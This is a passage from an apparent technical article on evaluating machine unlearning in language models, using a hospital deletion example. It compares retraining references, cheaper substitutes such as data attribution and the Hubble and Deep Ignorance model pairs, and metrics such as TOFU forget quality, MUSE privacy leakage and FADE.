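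The table gives the results of one pass of gradient ascent. The middle columns show how far the average log probability of a refusal fell, so a higher number means more forgetting. The last column shows how much the change in GSM8K accuracy varied between the four positions.

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last | Range of GSM8K changes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 | 47 |
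| Llama 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 | 12 |
| Llama 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 24 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 | 57 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 | 28 |

The models forgot most slowly when they had learned the refusals last, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. They mention one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their figures show two, both with SimNPO, on Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 14B. For Llama 1B, a fall of 0.18 means that refusals became about 16% less likely, and a fall of 5.34 means that they became about 200 times less likely. The two largest models forgot less overall, partly because the researchers used a smaller step size for them.

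In the hospital example, unlearning also took longer for the patient whose data was better memorized. But starting points cannot explain every difference, because some Llama models with nearly identical initial predictions still diverged during unlearning.

The GSM8K figures require more caution because Yu and colleagues write of lost accuracy but mark higher values as better, so it isn't clear whether a positive number is a loss or a gain. The range between positions is the same either way. But models whose accuracy changes by different amounts can still end up equal, for example if one falls from 60% to 30% and another from 40% to 30%. Their plots of log probabilities during unlearning are better evidence of divergence, since they show the models' actual values.

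The order of training also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In another experiment, researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers to each of 40 unsafe requests, using six training orders. They then unlearned one of the two harmful wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, but both wordings did in the other two. A test that used only the unlearned wording would have missed this difference.

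### Giving each training history its own reference

The hospital can address the theorem by retraining in the order it originally used. The reference for the model that learned A first is then trained on A without the patient's data, followed by B, and the reference for the other model is trained in the opposite order. The references may differ, so the unlearned models may differ too. If the two references predicted 5.8 and 7.9 days, 15 steps would be right for both models.

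Order-matched references therefore remove the contradiction for short runs, although the same number of steps may not suit both models. They don't help with long runs, because the distance between the two references is fixed while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing. At least one model must eventually move far from its own reference.

Order-matched references help even less with the language models. Removing the refusal stage leaves the same three stages in the same order, no matter where the refusal stage was. All four versions of a model therefore share one order-matched reference, apart from random variation between runs. If the versions differ by more than that variation after unlearning, at least one of them doesn't match the reference.

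Yu and colleagues did not train this reference, and they state that they did not aim to find which order ends closest to retraining. Their results show that training history matters, but not how far any model was from the correct result. Training each base model on the three remaining stages with several seeds would provide the missing comparison.

A local method that ignores training history cannot guarantee a match with retraining for every model it is applied to. Yu and colleagues prove this for gradient ascent in their linear setting and make it plausible for language models. They argue that a method can have only two of three properties: ignoring training history, using only the forget set, and matching retraining. A hospital that knows its model's training history can adjust the method to it, and can also use the retain set. According to Georgiev, Park and colleagues, most existing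 methods fine-tune with some combination of gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. Methods that use the retain set fall outside the theorem. Yu and colleagues object that such methods may need more and more retained data as the data become more varied, which would make them less practical but would not rule out a match with retraining.

Despite both challenges, the target is still defined for a developer who has recorded the procedure, including the order of its stages. But the result of that procedure may differ from what would have happened if the forget set had never existed. *Forget Unlearning* considers people who decide what to delete after seeing a published model. Suppose the hospital's model reveals patient 17's diagnosis, and ten relatives then withdraw their letters as well. Which letters remain depends partly on patient 17's letter, so even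 a retrained model can contain some information about it.

A developer who adapts someone else's model may not know the order of its training stages. "Retrained on the retain set" could then describe several reference models, one for each plausible order, so a claim to match retraining has no definite meaning until the developer specifies which one.

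## Substitutes for a full retraining run

Few developers can retrain a large language model every time they make an unlearning claim. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used about 200,000 GPU hours on *Hubble*, a suite of research models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many. Some developers also no longer have the original data or the exact training program.

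Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that anyone who had the retrained model could use it and would not need unlearning. That is true for a single request. But a developer who expects hundreds could retrain for a few of them, find out how close a method that needs less compute comes to the retrained models, and use that method for the rest. This would be evidence about the method in general, and the method could still fail on an unusual forget set.

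Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining is often infeasible but don't think this changes what a claim of influence removal means. When retraining is infeasible, they ask developers to use the strongest proxy reference available and justify the choice. Developers without a reasonable proxy can instead claim output suppression and test for that.

### Retraining only the affected stage

If the hospital had fine-tuned a downloaded model on its letters, it could train the reference model starting from that same download, as long as the download's training data didn't already include the 200 letters. If the hospital couldn't check that data, the comparison would support only the narrower claim that the unlearned model has lost whatever those letters contributed during fine-tuning.

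The later the forget set entered training, the less compute a partial retraining run takes, because the run repeats only that stage and the ones after it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. If the forget set appeared only in the second stage, repeating that stage would take about an eleventh of the compute for full training.

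Miao and colleagues consider this the typical case, because private data usually enters during fine-tuning and public pretraining data rarely leads to deletion requests. The New York Times lawsuit is an exception, and personal information is also common on the web pages that developers use for pretraining. Wei and colleagues note that models memorize differently in the two phases, so a method that passes a test on fine-tuning data may still fail on pretraining data.

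### Retraining a smaller model

A developer can instead run the experiment at a smaller scale. It trains a small original model and several small references, applies the unlearning method to the small original, and measures how far the result remains from the references. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so reducing both tenfold cuts the computation for each run to about 1%. This experiment measures how well the method works on small models. Comparing the small references with the large unlearned model would be pointless, because large and small models differ in most of their answers anyway.

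An experiment on a small model can make unlearning look too easy. In the Hubble suite, 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than 1-billion-parameter models on every task when both had seen a text equally often, and the larger models needed fewer copies to show a measurable effect. A small original model may therefore have learned so little from the forget set that there is little to remove.

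Shrinking the training data has the opposite effect and increases memorization. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens memorized the inserted texts better than the one trained on 500 billion, because the same number of copies made up a larger share of its data. The two errors may not cancel. Testing several model sizes is more informative than testing one, because if the distance from the references grows with size, it may be even larger for the full-size model.

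### Using an earlier checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint saved before the first forget example requires no extra training and has certainly not learned from the forget set, but it has not learned from the later retained data either. If the unlearned model answers more questions about the 200 letters than the checkpoint does, that may be only because it learned more about medicine from the other letters.

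If the training data was randomly ordered, there may be no useful checkpoint. If the hospital shuffled its 10,000 letters, the first of the 200 withdrawn ones would on average be about the 50th letter, which falls within the first 100-letter training step. The checkpoint works best when the forget set appeared as a block late in training. The hospital could then also resume training from the checkpoint without the withdrawn letters, and so produce a retrained reference by running only the remaining steps.

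### Model pairs trained with and without selected data

Two research groups have pretrained and published language models whose training data differs in selected parts, so others can test unlearning methods without paying for retraining. One of these releases, Hubble, has eight core models that cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of data (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data (with and without inserted texts).

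The inserted texts include book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues decided at random how often each text would appear, from 0 to 256 times. They first deleted 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the inserted texts, then spliced the copies between other documents, so that both models in a pair saw almost the same text in almost the same order. The copies total 79.9 million tokens, 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

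They then tried three unlearning methods on the largest model with insertions. They used passages from little-read books and invented biographies that the model had seen 256 times, and made half of these the forget set. Ideally, the unlearned model would perform like the model without insertions on the forget set and like the model before unlearning on everything else. None of the methods achieved this. All three moved the model closer to the target on the forget set but also damaged its memory of the half it should have kept.

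That ideal combines the results of two models, because nobody trained a model on only the half to be kept. Combining them assumes that removing one half would not change how the model handles the other. Wei and colleagues found support for a similar assumption when they trained three smaller models, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the privacy texts and one with only the benchmark texts. Each behaved on its own texts much like the model trained with all three groups. But two halves of the same set of biographies are more alike than biographies and benchmark questions, so they may affect each other more.

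The suite also has only one core model for each combination, so the variation between retraining runs is unknown. Few deletion requests concern a text that occurs 256 times. In the largest model, membership inference tests scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on texts with a single copy, but at least 0.98 on texts with 64 copies (0.5 is chance). If a hospital letter occurs once, such tests may find almost no difference between the original model and the reference, and a method that does nothing would pass. The same can happen with data seen early in training. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of memorizing them.

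O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could help someone develop a weapon. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on such topics, and the strictest filter deleted every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the second. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

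The researchers tested the filtered models on the biology questions from WMDP, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. On the full test, always choosing the longest of the four options gives 46% correct. In one version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no clear loss in other subjects and could still answer when the prompt contained the relevant passage. They also resisted further training on such texts, which matters for recovery tests.

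The forget set for this pair is everything the filter deleted, including a lot of harmless biology, because the researchers preferred to delete too much rather than too little. An unlearning method that receives only the 24,453 source documents has a different forget set, so the method may not be at fault if its result doesn't match the filtered model.

Both groups provide real retrained references, but only for their own models and the data they selected. These references are good evidence about an unlearning method, but they can't show that a company has removed a particular patient's letter from a different model.

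### Predicting the retrained model

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. A developer can use these estimates to predict what a retrained model would output without training one. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, predict the retrained model's output on an input x as

f(x) − Σ β_i(x), summed over all examples i in the forget set,

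where f(x) is the original model's output and β_i(x) is the estimated contribution of example i. Suppose the hospital's model gives the correct diagnosis for patient 17 a score of 2.0. The patient's own letter contributed 1.4 and a relative's letter, also in the forget set, contributed 0.3. The predicted score after retraining is then 0.3. Someone who counted only the patient's own letter would predict 0.6. Georgiev and colleagues found that ignoring such effects between examples did no harm when the forget set was random, but it led to worse predictions when it wasn't, and people rarely ask for the deletion of random examples.

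They estimated the contributions by training image classifiers on many random subsets of the data and fitting the β values to the results. In the examples they show, the predictions closely match the outputs of retrained models. But the estimates required training between 1,000 and 40,000 models. This can be worthwhile for a small model with many deletion requests, but for a large language model it would take far more computation than retraining once.

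Georgiev and colleagues also used the predictions as targets for unlearning, by training the original model further until its outputs matched them. A developer who does this needs a different reference for the evaluation, because any error in the predictions would also be in the unlearned model and comparing the two would not reveal it. Georgiev and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating their method against 100 retrained models.

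Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, need only one training run to estimate the contributions. They give every example a weight, which is 1 if the example is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. Working backwards through all the training steps, they calculate how fast an output would change if each weight fell slightly below 1. They then extend this change in a straight line to the weights w that describe the reduced dataset:

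f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1).

The method was tested by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means the order is exactly right, averaged 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model trained on instruction data. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma.

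These figures apply to retraining with the same starting parameters and data order as the original run. To predict how much retrained models vary, a developer would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted losses are the right size, although Ilyas and Engstrom's plots suggest that theirs are. Predictions are riskier for larger forget sets, because a straight line is less likely to describe a large change well.

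The method did much worse on a long pretraining run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps on the smaller model, 44.7% of the scores overflowed (became too large for the computer to represent). Limiting the scores' growth prevented this, but their correlations with actual retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, which could easily be chance. On the larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99 for stretches of 100 steps.

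Even within such short stretches, the ranking of individual pieces of text in one run barely predicted their ranking in another. When the researchers changed the seed, the optimizer or the number of examples per step, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was never above 0.09. An estimate that one letter mattered a great deal may therefore be right for the hospital's model but wrong for the same model trained with another seed.

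Adding up the scores can also hide the effect of a whole group. The arithmetic data included worked examples, whose average score was close to zero because helpful and harmful ones cancelled out. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random data. The deletion runs were longer than the stretches of training that MAGIC had scored, so this isn't a direct test of its predictions, but it suggests that developers should check attribution on removals as large as the one they want to make.

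Attribution is therefore most credible for short training stages, which also take the least compute to retrain. For these stages, it is more useful when a developer wants to compare many possible forget sets. MAGIC has to work back through the training run separately for every output it predicts, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes ways to reduce this computation when there are many outputs.

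### Evaluating without a retrained model

Some evaluations do not use a retrained reference model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* that training on a group of examples leaves a shared trace in how the model processes them. They test for this trace in the model's activations.

An evaluator takes a sample from the forget set, splits it at random into two halves of n examples each, and records the model's activations for both. The evaluator then measures how strongly the halves depend on each other with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion,

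HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

K and L are tables of how similar the activations are within each half, and H subtracts the averages. A value near zero indicates independence. Shuffling one half 200 times gives a distribution of values. The evaluator repeats this for a sample of retained training data and a sample the model never trained on. Unlearning counts as successful if the forget set's distribution is closer to the unseen sample's than to the retained sample's.

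Zhang and colleagues checked the test on models they had retrained without the forget set, five for each setting. They used it to sort samples into those the model had trained on and those it hadn't, and scored the results with F1, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.5. Average scores were 0.97 to 1.00 for a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 with samples of 2,000 images, but only 0.45 to 0.69 for AllCNN, a simpler network, on the same dataset with samples of 400. The hospital's 200 letters would be a smaller sample than either.

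The test also assumes that the forget set is a random part of the training data. Letters from a single clinic resemble each other more than randomly chosen letters do, and this could change the result whether or not the model had trained on them. The verdict depends only on which sample is closer, so a model that has lost most but not all of the trace would pass. The verdict would also mean little for a badly damaged model, because the researchers found no significant difference between training data and unseen data in a network with random parameters.

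Miao and colleagues instead start from an earlier checkpoint and try to correct for its lack of training on the retained data. Their method, DCUE, is for models fine-tuned on questions and answers, and the checkpoint is the model from before fine-tuning. For each question in the forget set, another language model picks out the key words in the correct answer, such as the name of a disease. The evaluator records the probability that the unlearned model and the earlier model each give to those words. The evaluator then does the same with similar questions that neither model trained on, to estimate how much the retained data changed the model's answers in general.

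In a simplified example, the earlier model gives the key words in unseen questions a typical probability of 10%, and the unlearned model gives them 30%. The retained letters seem to have added 20 points. If the earlier model gives the key words in the forget questions 12%, a retrained model should give them about 32%. An unlearned model that gives them 33% seems to have unlearned successfully, but one that gives them 70% has probably kept something from the forget set. The actual method compares whole distributions of probabilities using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

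Miao and colleagues say a good measure should give a retrained model the best possible score and a model that has unlearned nothing the worst. They report that DCUE comes closer to this than existing measures on several models and datasets. They also manually checked 200 of the word selections for each type of question and found that 97% were correct for the forget questions and 96% for the unseen ones.

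The correction depends on the unseen questions being similar enough to the forget questions that the retained data would affect both in the same way. It also uses the unlearned model's answers to the unseen questions. If unlearning left the model unable to answer any medical question, its scores would fall on both sets, and DCUE could score the damage as successful removal. A separate test on the retained letters would reveal the damage.

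| Substitute | Strongest claim it supports | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the affected stage | The model matches one that never saw the forget set in that stage | Copies in earlier stages |
| Retraining a smaller model | The method comes close to retraining at the sizes tested | Stronger memorization in large models |
| Earlier checkpoint | The model does no better on the forget set than before it first saw it | Everything it later learned from retained data |
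| Published model pairs | The method removes the selected data from those models | Other models and data, and the retraining spread |
| Data attribution | The outputs match predictions that proved accurate for similar removals | Long training runs, large forget sets and other seeds |
| Split-half independence test | The model treats a large, random forget set more like unseen data than training data | Partial removal, and small or unusual forget sets |
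| DCUE | The model is about as confident on the forget questions as on similar unseen ones | Damage that affects both sets of questions |

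## Comparing answers about the forgotten data

Once the hospital has a retrained reference, or a substitute for one, it can ask the reference and the unlearned model the same questions about the 200 letters. The unlearned model's target is the reference's score. If retrained models average 15 correct answers out of 100, as in the earlier example, an unlearned model that scores 0 is 15 points from the target, and one that scores 25 is 10 points away.

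The target is often well above zero when researchers score answers by text overlap. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about invented authors, uses ROUGE-L recall, the share of the expected answer's words that also occur in the model's answer in the same order. One expected answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that wrongly guesses romance in an otherwise identical sentence matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8. The 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2 scored 0.36 on the benchmark's questions before training on information about the invented authors and 0.98 afterward.

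The choice of target can decide which unlearning method looks best. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for such tests, compared eight methods on TOFU. Its forgetting score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score indicates less knowledge of the forget set. The retrained model scored 0.31, while GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, scored 0.97. GradDiff came first when the ranking counted only forgetting and usefulness, but last when it also included a privacy score, which measures how closely a model resembles the retrained one in membership inference tests.

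This second ranking still doesn't fully use the retrained model as the target. It counts the retrained model's forgetting score of 0.31 as a weakness, so that model's overall score is only 0.58. A method could therefore score higher than the retrained model by forgetting too much. Ranking methods by their distance from the retrained model on every score would prevent this.

### How TOFU measures forgetting

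Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, for a total of 4,000. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, or 40, 200 or 400 questions. The researchers fine-tune a ready-made model on all the pairs to get the original model, and fine-tune the same model on the retain set alone to get the reference. The benchmark therefore covers only data learned during fine-tuning.

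For each question, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio, which compares how likely the model finds five wrong answers with how likely it finds a correct one:

R = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(reworded correct answer)^(1/length).

The length is the number of tokens. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The correct answer is a paraphrase because the original model trained on the exact wording and may give it an unusually high probability. If the typical probability per token is 0.3 for the wrong answers and 0.5 for the correct one, the truth ratio is 0.6. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1. *Nullify* (2026), which presents a recent unlearning method, reports ratios that peaked at about 0.57 for the original model and centred on about 0.9 for the retrained models.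 Dorna and colleagues use the same name for a measure that rises when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so interpreting a reported truth ratio requires knowing which version the paper uses.

The evaluator then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models using the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as in DCUE. The test compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below a given value, and D is the largest difference between the two shares at any value. The p-value is the probability of a D at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value forget quality, and a score near 1 is best.

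In the paper's own checks, the original model scored about 10⁻¹⁹ when compared with a retrained model on 400 questions. Pairs of models that had both been trained without the test questions scored between 0.77 and 0.99, so the score can separate clear cases.

### How the number of questions changes the score

With n questions for one model and m for the other, the test finds a difference at the 5% level if

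D > 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)).

Both models answer the same questions, so n and m are equal. The smallest gap the test can detect is then about 0.30 with 40 questions, 0.14 with 200 and 0.10 with 400. Miao and colleagues give the full formula for the p-value. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) uses a simpler approximation, 2·e^(−nD²), which works well when the p-value is small. For a gap of 0.125, the full formula gives a forget quality of about 0.92 with 40 questions, 0.09 with 200 and 0.004 with 400. A developer could therefore get a better score for the same gap by testing on fewer questions.

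For this reason, results from different forget sets are hard to compare. In 2024, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried on Llama-2 scored above 0.01 with 40 questions. A few months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported 0.99 for a method called ULD. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reported that its method, GUARD-IT, scored 0.77 on a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.92 on one with 3 billion. Nullify, published in October 2026, scored 0.96 with 200 questions and 0.58 with 400.

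The last column of this table gives the gap that each published p-value implies. The first three rows compare the Llama-2 model, before any fine-tuning on TOFU, with retrained models.

| Compared with a retrained model | Questions | Forget quality | Largest gap, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made Llama-2 | 40 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
| Ready-made Llama-2 | 200 | 0.030 | 0.145 |
| Ready-made Llama-2 | 400 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
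| ULD | 40 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| GUARD-IT, 1 billion parameters | 40 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| GUARD-IT, 3 billion parameters | 40 | 0.92 | 0.125 |
| Nullify | 200 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Nullify | 400 | 0.58 | 0.055 |

Nullify's two scores look very different but come from almost the same gap. GUARD-IT's 0.92 comes from a gap more than twice as large as the one behind Nullify's 0.58. The gaps don't rank the methods either, because the studies used different models. But they do measure the size of a difference, which the p-value alone does not. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* also notes that forget quality measures "detectability rather than magnitude".

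The ready-made model passed at the 5% level only on the 40-question set, where its gap was largest. It failed on the other two sets even though it had never seen any of the authors. The retrained models had not seen the authors in the forget set either, but they had learned from the rest of TOFU what its answers look like. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has kept something from the forget set. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) likewise found that two-sample tests could detect a change of batch size and training length between models retrained on the same data.

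### Why passing the test doesn't prove equivalence

A high p-value means that the test did not find a difference, and a test with few questions misses many real differences. With 40 questions, a real gap of 0.2 would usually go undetected. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025), a statistics paper that uses a related test, cautions that passing does not confirm a model. It also notes that, with very large samples, the test can reject a model whose errors are too small to matter in practice. A claim of equivalence again needs a limit on the gap, chosen in advance.

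The standard formula also assumes that all the truth ratios are independent. In TOFU, both models answer the same questions, and there are 20 questions about each author. A calculation that accounted for this could give a different p-value, so scores near the threshold need particular caution.

A model can also match the reference's truth ratios while behaving quite differently. Maini and colleagues note that a model that produces gibberish may assign equally low probability to correct and incorrect answers, giving it ratios close to a retrained model's. This doesn't always happen, since their test easily distinguished a model with random parameters from the retrained ones. But on the larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable. The benchmark therefore pairs forget quality with a usefulness score, which combines nine measurements on the retain set,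 real authors and general knowledge.

Refusals are a harder problem because the model can stay useful on everything else. Nullify changes a model's activations while the model is answering, which makes it decline questions about the forgotten authors. Its truth ratios still resemble those of a retrained model, because the evaluator calculates them from prewritten answers rather than the model's own. A model could therefore score 0.96 even if it only suppresses its output.

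### MUSE and privacy leakage

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real texts instead of invented people. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books and tested eight unlearning methods. Three scores measure text overlap on a scale from 0 to 100. One is for how much of a text the model reproduces when given its beginning, and the other two are for its answers to questions about the forget set and the retain set. The researchers also tracked how the retain score changed with larger forget sets and with several deletion requests in a row.

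The fourth score, privacy leakage, starts with a membership inference test on texts in the forget set and similar texts that the model never trained on. The result is a number called AUC, and 0.5 is again chance. Privacy leakage is

(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model,

usually as a percentage. The comparison with the retrained model matters because the two groups of texts may differ anyway, for example in their subject. A test could then separate them even with a model that had trained on neither.

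The sign of this score depends on how AUC is defined. Lee, Huang and colleagues define it as the probability that a random forget text looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. Their AUC is almost 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained model, so the original model's leakage is about (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or −100%. If unlearning makes every forget text look less familiar than any unseen text, AUC is 1 and leakage is about +113%. A negative score therefore means that the method removed too little, and a positive one means that it pushed the model too far. Many other papers define AUC in the opposite direction, so that a successful test scores near 1, and the same formula would then give the original model about +89%. Calculating the original model's score is a quick way to check the definition, because the score should be negative.

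These are some of the results for news articles:

| Model | Text reproduced | Forget questions | Privacy leakage | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |
| NPO with a penalty for changed answers on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
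| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6% | 28.3 |

Only privacy leakage is calculated using the retrained model. For the first two scores, Lee, Huang and colleagues list the retrained model's results for comparison but treat anything lower as success. By that standard, gradient ascent is perfect on both, even though its scores differ from the retrained model's by 20.8 and 33.1 points. Its privacy leakage is also within 0.2 percentage points of the range they accept, −5% to 5%, although it can no longer answer any questions about the retain set.

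The unlearning method "Who's Harry Potter" reproduces almost exactly as much text as the retrained model, but its privacy leakage score is the furthest from zero in the table. The researchers label it as having removed too little, but by their sign rule, its score of +109.6% means it removed too much. A score of zero can also mislead, because AUC averages over all the texts. If half of the forget texts looked more familiar than any unseen text and the other half less familiar, AUC would be 0.5, even though a test of each text separately could distinguish them from unseen texts.

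### Comparing the answers that models generate

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, object to any score that depends on answers written in advance. They used gradient ascent to unlearn 40 TOFU questions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Forget quality, which they report as a logarithm, so 0 is the best score, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet in the examples they print, the model still gave the original answers word for word. When they calculated the score from the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it fell to −31.05.

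They describe these figures as base-10 logarithms, but a test with 40 questions cannot produce a value below about −22.7 on that scale, so the scale must be different. The direction of the change still supports their point about wording. The example shows that a large improvement in the score can mean very little forgetting. It doesn't show that a model with perfect recall can pass, because −5.03 is well below the 5% threshold whether the logarithm is base-10 or natural.

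Their alternative, FADE, compares answers that the two models generate themselves. The evaluator draws 100 answers per question from each model and calculates how likely both models find every answer. If p_R(x) and p_U(x) are the probabilities that the retrained and the unlearned model give to an answer x, then

FADE = average of log(p_R(x)/p_U(x)) over the retrained model's answers + average of log(p_U(x)/p_R(x)) over the unlearned model's answers.

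The score is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit. Suppose, when asked for patient 17's diagnosis, retrained models guess a common illness 90% of the time and refuse to answer 10% of the time, while the unlearned model guesses that illness 10% of the time and refuses 90% of the time. Each half of the formula gives 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9 ≈ 1.76, so FADE is about 3.5. The refusals count as a difference from the reference even though they reveal nothing.

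Cho and colleagues tested five methods on all three TOFU forget sets. They measured the retraining spread as the FADE between models retrained with three different seeds. No method's FADE fell to that level. NPO and DPO (which trains a model to prefer refusals) often levelled off far above it. Gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further from the reference as unlearning continued.

One question asked for the profession of an invented author's father, which none of the retrained models had seen. Three of them gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. The model unlearned with DPO gave it a probability of roughly one in 900 million. The retrained models disagreed about another answer, "a professional videographer", with probabilities ranging from about 30% to less than 0.2%, which is another reason to train several references.

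The researchers also applied FADE to image generators that had unlearned an artist's style. They had to approximate the probability of an image from the errors the model makes when it removes noise, so these figures are less exact than those for text.

| Compared with a retrained model | Monet | Picasso | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Original model | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
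| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |

An image classifier found the forgotten style in none of ESD's pictures and in at most 2% of EDiff's. Yet all four methods in the study, including these two, left the model further from the retrained reference than it had been before unlearning. When prompted for an unknown style, the retrained models produced pictures in a consistent but wrong style, while the models unlearned with ESD and EDiff produced pictures with hardly any style.

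In the image experiment, the retrained models had seen none of the three styles, whereas each unlearned model had to forget only one. This mismatch probably doesn't explain such large distances, but a comparison with models retrained without only the relevant style would have shown whether it does. FADE values are also hard to interpret because a few answers to which one model assigns extremely low probability can dominate the average. A rise in FADE after unlearning therefore means that the model has moved away from the reference, but not necessarily that it has kept more of the forgotten data.

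### Testing the measures themselves

Dorna and colleagues checked 12 measures on models whose training data they knew. They trained 60 versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. For half of them, the training data included the facts from a TOFU forget set of 400 questions, in the original form, as paraphrases or as biographies. The training data for the other half included none of these facts, and some of these models were trained on wrong answers or biographies of celebrities instead. A measure is faithful if it gives higher scores to the models trained on the facts. They report this as an AUC, where 1 is perfect.

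They also tested robustness on about 400 unlearned models, leaving out those that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or that a measure did not class as unlearned. In one test, they trained a model on the forget set again for one pass. If, for example, the measured knowledge rises by 0.2 in a retrained model and by 0.4 in the unlearned one, the measure gets a robustness of 0.5. The measure probably missed something that the unlearned model still knew. In the other test, they stored the parameters with 4 bits each, which should not bring any knowledge back, so a measure loses points if its score rises afterwards.

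| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to retraining on the forget set | Robustness to 4-bit storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Membership inference from the model's loss | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength did best overall. It measures how little of the correct answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. A model that needs the first 3 of 10 tokens scores 0.7. ROUGE was less faithful, perhaps because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the correct one.

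The faithfulness test shows whether a measure can detect knowledge, but not whether an unlearned model matches a retrained one. Dorna and colleagues did not include forget quality or privacy leakage among the 12 measures. Their result for the truth ratio therefore supports using the ratio to look for remaining knowledge, but doesn't validate the p-value that TOFU calculates from it. They used one model size and one dataset of invented authors, and note that the results need checking in other settings. The hospital could run a similar test with its own questions, checking that a measure separates its original model from several retrained ones before using it to judge an unlearned model.

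## Comparing with many retrained models

Most of the scores so far combine the answers to all the questions about the forget set, so Patient 17 can't learn from a good average whether the model has forgotten their letter. To find out, the hospital has to compare many unlearned models with many retrained ones, one letter at a time.

### Testing a single letter

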